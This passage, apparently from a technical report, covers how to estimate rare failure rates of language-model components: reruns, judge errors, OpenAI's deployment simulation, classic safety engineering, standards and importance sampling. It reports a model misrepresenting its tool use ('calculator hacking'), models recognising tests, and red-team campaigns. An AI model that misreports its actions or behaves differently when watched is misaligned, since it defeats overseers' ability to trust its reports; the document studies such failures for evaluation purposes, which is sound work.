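With 100 requests, there is an 82% chance that all 100,000 runs will succeed. A tester who then applied the rule of three to the number of runs would report an upper limit of one in 33,000, but the true rate is almost seven times higher. A limit of 3/m, where m is the number of inputs, holds however p(x) varies. For 100 requests, that limit is 3%.

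Reruns make more sense when new inputs are expensive, for instance because an expert has to write each one. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the number of runs per input that minimises the variance for a fixed budget:

k = √(E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/Var[p(x)] × cost of a new input/cost of a run)

In the refund example, the ratio of the two variances is about 4. If a new request costs 25 times as much as a run, the best choice is ten runs per request.

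Zhou and colleagues measured both variances for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited reruns would therefore have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows that unlimited reruns would remove two-thirds of the variance on a test whose success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. For Zhou and colleagues' median model, they would have removed about a quarter. Their models ran at a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably make reruns more useful.

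Treating all the runs as independent made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem to estimate the two variances. This works less well for rare failures, because a pilot with 500 refund requests would have a 61% chance of containing no forged note. If it contained none, the tester would greatly underestimate the variation between inputs.

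Different inputs can also be too similar to count separately. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) used mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in a set of templates. The standard deviation of a model's score on 100 problems was 2.65 percentage points when each problem came from its own template, but 9.24 points when they came from ten templates. Similarly, a retailer that asked a language model to write 300,000 variations on 50 complaints could not count them as 300,000 separate tests.

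Estimating p(x) for a particular input still requires running that input repeatedly. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), for example, ran each safety prompt 100 times at each temperature setting.

### Errors by the judge

So far we have assumed that the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that the component's true failure rate is one in 100,000, and that the judge flags 90% of failures (its sensitivity) and one in 1,000 harmless outputs (its false-positive rate). In a million outputs, there will be about ten failures, and the judge will flag about nine of them, along with about 1,000 harmless outputs. Only 0.9% of the flagged outputs are real failures, and the apparent failure rate is about 100 times the true one.

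Running the component more often doesn't help, because false flags increase in proportion. Even a component that never failed would have an apparent failure rate of one in 1,000. For half of the flags to be real, the judge's false-positive rate would have to be about one in 110,000.

If the sensitivity s and false-positive rate f are known, a tester can correct for them. The apparent rate is r = sμ + f(1 − μ), which gives

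μ = (r − f)/(s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for errors in diagnostic tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges. The tester estimates s and f by comparing the judge's decisions with human labels on a calibration set of outputs. The confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in r and in the estimates of s and f.

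For rare failures, the main source of error is the estimate of f. With 10,000 harmless outputs in the calibration set, the judge would flag about ten, and the estimate of f would have a standard deviation of about 0.0003, more than 30 times the failure rate the tester wants to measure. With ten million outputs, the error would still be about as large as the failure rate. But people who labelled ten million outputs would find about 100 failures and could estimate the rate to within 10% without using the judge.

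The correction also becomes unstable when s is close to f (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026), because the denominator is then close to zero.

A regulator may only need to know whether the failure rate is below some threshold α. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts α into a threshold for the apparent rate, f + (s − f)α, then lowers it to allow for errors in estimating s and f. The method limits the chance of approving an unsafe model, and it can need fewer human labels than a direct test if the judge is good enough. However, the paper's main illustration uses a threshold of 25%. With a threshold of one in 100,000 and the judge above, the tester would have to distinguish an apparent rate of 0.001009 from the 0.001 of a component that never fails.

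Having people check the flagged outputs is usually more practical. In the example, they would read about 1,009 outputs instead of a million and confirm nine failures. Dividing nine by the sensitivity gives an estimate of ten failures per million.

Checking the judge's flags can't reveal the failures it missed. If people find no real failure among the flags, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/(ns) rather than 3/n, where n is the number of runs and s is the judge's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 runs if the judge catches every failure, 333,000 if it catches 90%, and about 1.4 million if it catches 22%. Estimating the sensitivity requires examples of real failures, which are scarce, so testers often have to write their own. A judge may catch these more easily than the failures that occur in practice.

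*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. Its language-model judges look for 21 kinds of failure, such as mishandling a student's crisis or giving false information. Of the 4,002 flags they raised, 24 marked real failures. The team rewrote the judges' instructions to exclude borderline cases, chose a judge model for each kind of failure, and in most cases required several runs of the judge to agree before raising a flag. After these changes, 43 of 88 flags marked real failures.

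A model tends to misread the same text in the same way each time, so requiring several runs of a judge to agree removes fewer false positives than it would if mistakes were independent between runs. With independent mistakes, requiring three runs to agree would reduce a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 to one in a billion. One of MagicSchool's judges raised a flag only if five runs agreed, yet all 20 of its flags on a set of test cases were false.

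The team also checked that the judges still caught severe failures, using 570 synthetic examples. The judges caught all 570, but some kinds of failure had only 12 examples. For those kinds, the 95% confidence interval for the judges' sensitivity extends down to 73.5%, even if the examples are realistic.

A judge can also miss almost everything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. An automatic check flagged none of 100 conversations, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. Based on the check's results, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check wrote notes about possible bugs in 125, but the software didn't use these notes and reported a failure only when the agent crashed or broke a hard-coded rule. When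 sensitivity and the false-positive rate are both zero, the correction formula becomes zero divided by zero.

### Deployment simulation

Even a perfect judge can only measure failures on the inputs in the test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to make those inputs as realistic as possible. They worked at OpenAI, where they could use conversations with an existing model to predict how its successor would behave. The method has five steps:

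1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the instructions for a judge model in each category of misbehaviour. The share of responses that it flags is the forecast.
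5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories, including hateful content, invented facts and lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts six weeks later, after the release but before any of them had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

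OpenAI's usual safety tests include prompts that have caused misbehaviour in the past. For the nine categories that these prompts also covered, the researchers compared how well the simulation and the prompts predicted whether a rate would rise or fall. Across the three releases, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the prompts in seven. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, and the simulation was correct in all four. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

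According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

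Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of cases. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so there was no evidence of an overall improvement (p = 0.66).

The simulation had smaller errors in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This suggests that it detects large changes but adds error when little has changed. However, developers don't know before release which categories will change, so they can't tell which forecasts to trust.

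To find the sources of error, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had already had with GPT-5.4. Any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment, such as the software that runs the model or the tools it can use. Comparing these results with those on GPT-5.2's conversations isolated the effect of the change in inputs. The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been simulated perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

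This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulated environment more easily than they can predict what users will do. In a separate experiment with coding agents, the team used another language model to imitate the agents' tools. A judge compared one real run with one simulated run and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time at first, but 49.5% of the time once the imitating model had access to the original code and records of past tool use, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

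The comparison with real rates can miss the judge's errors, because the same judge was used for both the forecasts and the outcomes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would add ten cases per 100,000 to both figures and make them look more alike. Many of the measured rates were only a few cases per 100,000, so even a small false-positive rate would matter.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a simulation of 200,000 responses would contain one case on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. The limit for discovering a new kind of misbehaviour is higher. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automatic search would notice anything that occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 real responses from GPT-5.4, they could rule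 out new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of about 2.9 in 100,000, nearly seven times the limit from the rule of three.

OpenAI also used the method before releasing GPT-5.5, and its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) includes it among the company's current methods.

### When deployment differs from the test

An upper limit such as 3/n applies after release only if the runs were independent, the component stays the same, the test inputs represent those it will receive in use, and nobody chooses inputs to make it fail.

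Similar inputs can make test runs dependent, and so can stored answers. If a server saves its answer to a request and returns it whenever the same request arrives, 1,000 runs of that request provide no more information than one.

The retailer's 300,000 clean runs no longer bound the failure rate once anyone changes the model, its instructions, its decoder settings or its tools. The judge must also stay the same. When a supplier upgraded the model behind one of MagicSchool's judges, the share of responses it passed for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although Rohlfs and colleagues found that the responses had not become worse.

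If no type of input is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most w times the rate in the test. For example, suppose a test shows a failure rate below one in 100,000, and gift cards then rise from 1% to 10% of refund requests while the other requests keep the same proportions relative to each other. Here w is 10, so the failure rate in deployment is below one in 10,000. If a type of request appears in deployment but never appeared in the test, there is no finite w, and the test sets no limit on the failure rate in deployment.

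Kaur found that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Real attacks may resemble these prompts more closely than those queries do, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare.

A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as tests or real use. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests.

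Random sampling is a poor way to estimate the risk from an attacker, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. In the refund example, a customer who sends a forged note three times has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once, even if the average failure rate is very low.

A red team that searches for such inputs provides a different kind of evidence. Its attempts are not independent, because each builds on the results of the last, so Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it uses hundreds of prompts. The strength of the evidence from an unsuccessful campaign depends on how often the same campaign would succeed against safe and unsafe models. Suppose it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. An unsuccessful campaign then reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, the odds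 fall by a factor of only 1.5. Measuring the success rate against unsafe models requires a model known to be unsafe. According to Kaur, developers often build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them.

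## How risk analysis for deterministic software differs

Conventional software consists of instructions that programmers write, and it normally produces the same output every time it receives the same input and has the same stored data. Safety engineers have analysed such programs for decades in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Many of their methods also work for learned components, but some need a complete specification to test against or a line of code to correct, which learned components lack.

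For comparison, suppose the retailer used a hand-written refund program instead of a language model.

### Hazard analysis and fault trees

Safety engineers start from the possible harm and work back to its causes. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) sets out the usual steps. Engineers identify the hazards, judge how likely and serious each one is, choose safeguards, write safety requirements, build the system, test it against the requirements and monitor it in use. In some industries they must also obtain certification.

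In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues combine two established techniques for the early steps. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which began in the chemical industry. A team applies guide words such as "too much", "too little" and "no" to the system's intended operation. For the refund program, "too much" would mean an overpayment and "no" would mean a refund that never arrives.

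The other technique is the fault tree. Engineers put the harmful event at the top and connect it through logic gates to its basic causes. An event under an OR gate happens if any of its causes happens, and an event under an AND gate happens only if all of them do. For example, suppose the payment system blocks any refund larger than the original price. A large overpayment then requires the program to calculate a wrong amount and the block to fail. If the program makes such an error once in 100,000 requests, the block fails once in 1,000 attempts, and the two failures are independent, then

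P(overpayment) = 0.00001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁸

Engineers can also work backwards through the tree from a target failure rate. If the target is one overpayment in 100 million requests and the block fails once in 1,000 times, the program may make this error at most once in 100,000 requests.

The calculation is very sensitive to the assumption of independence. If 1% of the wrong amounts come from a corrupted price record that the block also reads, the block will fail in all of those cases. The probability of an overpayment is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is 11 times the probability calculated under independence.

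### Random hardware failures and systematic faults

Some of the basic causes in a fault tree are physical parts wearing out or breaking, which engineers call random hardware failures. Identical parts fail at different times, so a manufacturer can test many of them and estimate a failure rate. A backup part can greatly reduce the risk from these failures.

Software fails because someone made a mistake in the specification, design or code, not because it wears out. Engineers call such a mistake a systematic fault. Every copy of the program contains the same fault, so a backup copy gives no protection against it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that complex hardware has design faults too. Replacing a program with an equally complicated circuit therefore doesn't solve the problem.

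To find systematic faults, engineers review the code and trace each requirement to the lines that implement it. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have executed, because tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run. Full coverage doesn't show that the program is correct, since a line can work for one value and fail for another.

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program satisfies a precise specification, and it can cover every input. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the proof may contain an error, and that it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Proof tools have since improved, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

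### One fault from discovery to retest

Suppose the refund program subtracts a $5 restocking fee from the price of each returned item. It stores the result in cents as an unsigned 16-bit number, which can hold only whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. For a $3 item the result should be −200. That is out of range, so the value wraps around to 65,336, and the program orders a refund of $653.36.

An accountant notices the payment. A programmer enters the same request, gets the same wrong amount and traces it to the subtraction. From the cause, the programmer can also tell that every return of an item that costs less than the fee will fail. The programmer adds a line that sets the refund to zero in those cases, and a colleague reviews the change.

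The programmer then runs the original request again. One correct result shows that this request is fixed, because the program will give the same result every time. The programmer also tests prices of $4.99, $5.00 and $5.01, since errors are especially common at boundaries, and could test all 65,536 prices that the program can store. The team then reruns its older tests to check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

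Searching the surrounding code is also worthwhile because defects can cluster. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, cite an analysis of a numerical library in which about 20% of the parts contained all the known defects.

Repairs can introduce new faults, and a new fault may be worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that in some large systems, a repair eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

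### Integrity levels and failure targets

IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a target failure rate. Some systems, such as an emergency shutdown, act only on demand, while others operate continuously. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the targets together with the amount of failure-free operation that would support them at 95% confidence:

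| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |

The numbers of demands and hours come from applying the rule of three to the strict end of each range. They appear in an advisory annex about existing software. For new software, developers mainly follow recommended practices, which become more demanding at higher levels. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of the standard still disagreed about what failure rate these practices justify. They argued that good practice is evidence that a program may contain no faults, which is different from evidence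 that its failure rate is below a particular number.

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, defines levels from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. The level determines how much review, testing and coverage the developer must provide. Daniels and Tudor note that the standard explicitly warns against inferring a failure rate from the level.

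### Why deterministic software also fails with a probability

Daniels and Tudor take roughly the view that a learned component fails at random while a conventional program is simply right or wrong, and they reject most statistical estimates of software reliability.

Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, point out that a deterministic program can still have a failure probability, because its inputs arrive at random. For such a program, p(x), the probability of failure on input x, is always 0 or 1, and the average failure rate is the probability that the program fails on the next input. If a refund program fails only when an item costs less than the restocking fee, and one request in 100,000 concerns such an item, its average failure rate is one in 100,000.

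Daniels and Tudor have a stronger objection to how people estimate this probability. The usual formulas assume that every run has the same chance of failure, but a program's stored data and surroundings change. A program with a 16-bit counter might work 65,535 times and fail the next time. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020.

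If a tester treated those hours as independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of one failure in 11,680 hours. But the program fails on one day in every 1,461, so the limit is about eight times too low. The error comes from the choice of test inputs. A tester who set the clock to random dates would have a 95% chance of finding the fault within about 4,400 tests. But the tester must first realise that the date matters, and Daniels and Tudor argue that it is very difficult to identify everything a program depends on. A language model that receives the date in its instructions presents the same difficulty.

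### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of testing for the most critical software. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate should conclude after t₀ hours without a failure. Their answer is

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure justifies only even odds of surviving another thousand. Even odds of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. An observer could justify those odds with less testing only by starting with strong confidence in the software, which would itself need evidence.

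In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies under test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

Repeatedly testing and repairing a program doesn't avoid the problem. Reliability growth models use the times between past failures to predict how reliable the program will be after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

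Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time increased nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to failure increased less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

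Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and take a majority vote of the programs' outputs. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

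Part of the reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Even if two teams work separately, the probability that both versions fail on a random input is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the failure rate across inputs. The same formula applies to two runs of one learned component. The more difficulty varies between inputs, the more often the versions fail together. Voting can still help, and Daniels and Tudor cite an estimate from the same experiment that it reduced failures by a factor of five to nine. But Butler and Finelli showed that without independence, a tester has to measure joint failures directly, which again takes an impractical amount of testing.

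These conclusions depend on the target and on how often the system runs. A flight control system may process ten inputs a second, so an hourly failure limit requires an extremely low failure rate per input. Butler and Finelli calculated that about 16 months of testing could show that a system with one input a day meets the same target, if each test took a tenth of a second. It is also feasible to test for the retailer's target of one failure in 100,000 requests.

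Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit on how reliable engineers could show software to be. Cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. They argued that in such tests, doubts about the test software and how it checks outputs matter more than the number of runs.

For the most critical systems, engineers therefore try to avoid depending on a program being extremely reliable. Under the British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993, a safety analysis could never assume that software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reduction in risk had to come from separate protection. *Design for Validation* states the general principle that a system's reliability should not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately.

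Engineers also keep critical functions small and separate, make only small changes to proven designs, and combine testing with review and proof. In the refund example, the block on large payments is one such small, separate function. It only compares two numbers, so engineers can check it thoroughly even if they can't check the program that decides on refunds.

### Execution-time analysis

Engineers of real-time systems already apply extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and of values above a high threshold, to conventional software. A deterministic program can give the same output every time but take longer in some runs than in others, for instance because of the state of the processor's memory. In a car or an aircraft, a correct answer that arrives too late can be dangerous, so engineers measure many execution times and extrapolate to the longest ones they should expect.

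Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan (2024), in *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory*, illustrate the method with a server that applies filters to photographs. From the first 419 response times, they estimated the time that one request in 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 would exceed on average. They compared these estimates with the longest times in later requests:

| Later requests | Estimate | 95% interval | Longest observed time |
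|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16.0 s | 15.4–16.7 s | 16.7 s |
| 1,000 | 16.3 s | 15.5–17.0 s | 16.7 s |
| 2,000 | 16.5 s | 15.4–17.7 s | 16.8 s |
| 4,000 | 16.9 s | 15.4–18.4 s | 17.2 s |

All four estimates were below the longest observed time, although the intervals included it. Some shortfall is normal, because if one request in 500 exceeds a certain time on average, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 500 will.

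The researchers then applied the method to machine-learning software. The method accurately predicted the longest times in 57% of cases for four popular training algorithms and in 75% of cases for three neural networks that controlled machines.

Extreme value theory suits execution time because every run produces a number, and the slower ordinary runs help estimate how slow the slowest possible run would be. A test that records only whether a refund was correct doesn't show how close the run came to failing, so the retailer would need a score that does in order to use the theory on the refund component.

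### What changes for a learned component

Now suppose the retailer uses the language model again and finds that it has accepted a forged manager's note. The model accepts this note in 20% of runs, so a single rerun has an 80% chance of producing the correct refusal. Ten reruns have an 89% chance of showing the failure at least once.

Engineers can't trace a model's failure to a faulty line of code, because its behaviour comes from numerical weights acquired in training. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people can't interpret these weights, which makes it hard to trace a requirement to the part of the model that implements it. Structural coverage also loses its value, because every input activates all of the network's artificial neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage.

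In the conventional program, engineers could tell from the cause of the fault exactly which other requests would fail. With the model, they have to guess whether it would also accept a forged note in a different style, or a genuine note for the wrong order.

They might rewrite the model's instructions or ask the supplier to retrain it. One correct run afterwards would prove very little. They would need 299 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the model now accepts this particular note in less than 1% of runs. They could not draw definite conclusions about any other note from those runs.

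Retraining adjusts weights that the model uses for all its inputs, so fixing one failure can cause others. For example, the model might stop accepting forged notes but start refusing genuine ones. Repairs to conventional software can also cause new failures, but programmers can see which parts of the program use the line they changed. After retraining, the retailer has to test the whole component again.

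Engineers also lack a complete specification. The retailer can state a clear limit on overpayments, but it can't write down every feature that distinguishes a genuine note from a forged one, so it relies on examples. The National Academies point out that a specification made of examples is always incomplete, because examples can never cover every possible input. Developers have to assume that the model will respond sensibly to inputs that fall between its training examples.

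Researchers can prove only limited properties of machine-learning models. For some image classifiers, they can prove that changing a particular image by less than a certain amount will not alter the model's answer. The National Academies describe the kinds of change these proofs cover as highly restrictive, and the methods do not work for large networks, so verification has to rely on testing.

The safeguards around a learned component can be conventional. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers the use of ordinary safety functions to protect equipment that an AI system controls. The retailer can use the same block on large refunds whether a program or a language model makes the decision, and it can prove that the block works.

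### Making the model deterministic

The retailer could make reruns agree by fixing the seed or using greedy decoding, and by controlling numerical differences. Engineers could then reproduce any failure, and one run would show whether a particular request fails.

Failures would still occur, but now the same inputs would cause them every time. For example, each forged note succeeds in 20% of runs when outputs vary. If the retailer gave every distinct request its own fixed seed, about 20% of the notes would succeed every time and the rest would never succeed. The average failure rate would still be about one in 5,000. Resending a failed note would not help, but changing a word might, and a customer could reuse a successful note indefinitely.

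Using one seed for every request is also risky because the decoder then uses the same sequence of random numbers each time. If the decision to approve a refund depends on the first token, the model might accept all of the forged notes or none. The failure rate averaged over all possible seeds would be the same as before, but with one seed in five, the component would fail on one request in 1,000.

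Greedy decoding can change the average failure rate. If the decision depends on one token, a failure with a 20% probability under sampling never happens, while one with a 60% probability happens every time. The average rate may fall, but it need not reach zero. Angell and colleagues still found failures in their greedy tests.

A fixed seed also doesn't make the failures predictable. Ladkin and colleagues give the example of a random number generator, which is deterministic, but in practice the only way to find out what number it will produce is to run it. Similarly, engineers would have to run the refund component on a request to learn whether it fails.

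A deterministic component still needs a statistical test over its inputs. Repeating a request provides no new information, so a test of 300,000 runs requires 300,000 different requests. If the model's instructions contain the date, the same message can still succeed one day and fail the next.

### A reliability model for learned classifiers

Dong and colleagues, a team led from the University of Liverpool, adapted conventional reliability analysis to classifiers, models that assign each input to a category. They estimate the probability of misclassification per random input:

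λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here I(x) is 1 if the model misclassifies input x and 0 if it doesn't. Op(x), the operational profile, is the distribution of inputs in use. For a deterministic classifier, λ is the average failure rate.

Their method uses each available image to learn about the similar images around it. The researchers estimate the operational profile from a dataset. Around each image they define a small region of slightly altered versions and estimate what share of that region the model misclassifies. They then combine the regions according to how often inputs from each one occur:

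λ ≈ Σᵢ (probability of region i) × (share of region i that the model misclassifies)

Suppose 90% of inputs come from regions where one input in a million is misclassified, and 10% come from regions where one in 10,000 is. The estimated overall misclassification rate is then about one in 92,000, and the less reliable regions account for over 90% of it.

The method works only if all the images in a region belong to the same category. Dong and colleagues cite evidence that this is usually true, because pictures of different objects differ by much more than the small changes researchers normally test. A tester therefore knows the correct answer for each altered image without asking a person.

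The assumption is less plausible for text, where "I bought this 20 days ago" and "I bought this 90 days ago" differ by one character but may require opposite decisions. The estimate also depends on the operational profile, which is difficult to estimate for high-dimensional inputs such as images.

The researchers connect the component to the larger system with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and a fault tree. They set a safety target for the whole system, such as being at least as safe as a human or a conventional system. They use the fault tree to convert this into a target for λ, and the developers retrain and reassess the model until it meets that target. The researchers applied their methods to simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

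### Standards for learned components in late 2026

The aviation industry is developing a standard for learned components, ED-324, but it is not yet in force. *WG-114*, the web page of a working group at EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, listed it as a draft in December 2026, with a target publication date of 31 December. Bezzecchi and colleagues had expected it in mid-2026. The standard will cover the quality of training data, the training and verification of the model, and whether the model still performs as well after engineers install it on an aircraft.

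According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first version will apply only to levels C and D, because the working group could not agree on guidance for the more critical levels A and B. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was concerned that the draft focused on how developers build a model rather than how the finished model performs. It wants direct evidence about the model, including its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly.

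The FAA has worked through individual cases. In one, Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, to replace a slower conventional calculation. The network belongs to level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance, and the network had to meet the same requirements as conventional level D software.

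For industry in general, the 2024 ISO/IEC report describes risks and available methods. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, was still in preparation in 2026. The comment period on a draft of its third part, which gives example applications, closed on 11 April, according to the ISO/IEC project record.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) initially accepts learned components only below levels A and B, and only if developers train them in advance on labelled examples. Its guidance also calls for numerical limits on how much worse a model could perform on new data. In response to the EU's AI Act, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that these cover models that learn from data with or without labels, and that EASA plans to extend them to generative AI later. An airline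 that wanted to use a language model in a safety-related role would have to wait for that extension or seek individual approval.

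## Importance sampling: making failures common and reweighting them

Naive sampling needs about a million runs to estimate a failure probability of one in 10,000 to within 10%. Importance sampling needs far fewer, because the tester draws outputs from a different distribution in which failures are common, then reweights them to correct for the change. Researchers have mostly used it on language models to estimate p(x), the probability of failure on one fixed input.

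### The estimator

Let P(y) be the probability that the component gives output y to input x, and let h(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure probability is the sum over all possible outputs

p(x) = Σ P(y) h(y)

The tester chooses a proposal distribution, Q, which gives each output a probability Q(y). Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

p(x) = Σ Q(y) × h(y) × P(y)/Q(y)

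This is the average of h(y) × P(y)/Q(y) over outputs drawn from Q. The tester therefore draws N outputs from Q and calculates

estimate = (1/N) × Σᵢ h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ)

The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is the importance weight. If a failure is 1,000 times as common under Q as under P, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. As long as Q can produce every failure the component can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals p(x) on average over repeated tests.

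Suppose the component overpays a particular refund request with probability 0.0001, and the proposal does so with probability 0.1. If the proposal makes every overpayment more common by the same factor, each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. In 1,000 runs of the proposal, the tester would expect about 100 failures. If there were 103, the estimate would be 103 × 0.001/1,000, or 0.000103.

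When the weights are equal, the relative error depends only on r, the proposal's failure probability:

√((1 − r)/(rN))

Here it is √(0.9/100), or about 9.5%. Naive sampling would need about 1.1 million runs to do as well.

Importance sampling doesn't correct the judge's errors. In this example, harmless outputs are slightly less common under the proposal than under the component, so their average weight is about 1.11. A false flag on one of them counts as much as about 1,110 real failures. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, the expected estimate is about 0.0011, the same as with naive sampling and 11 times the true rate. But only about 100 outputs are flagged, so people can check them all.

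### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as the component does:

Q*(y) = P(y) h(y)/p(x)

Every weight is then exactly p(x), so a single run would give the right answer.

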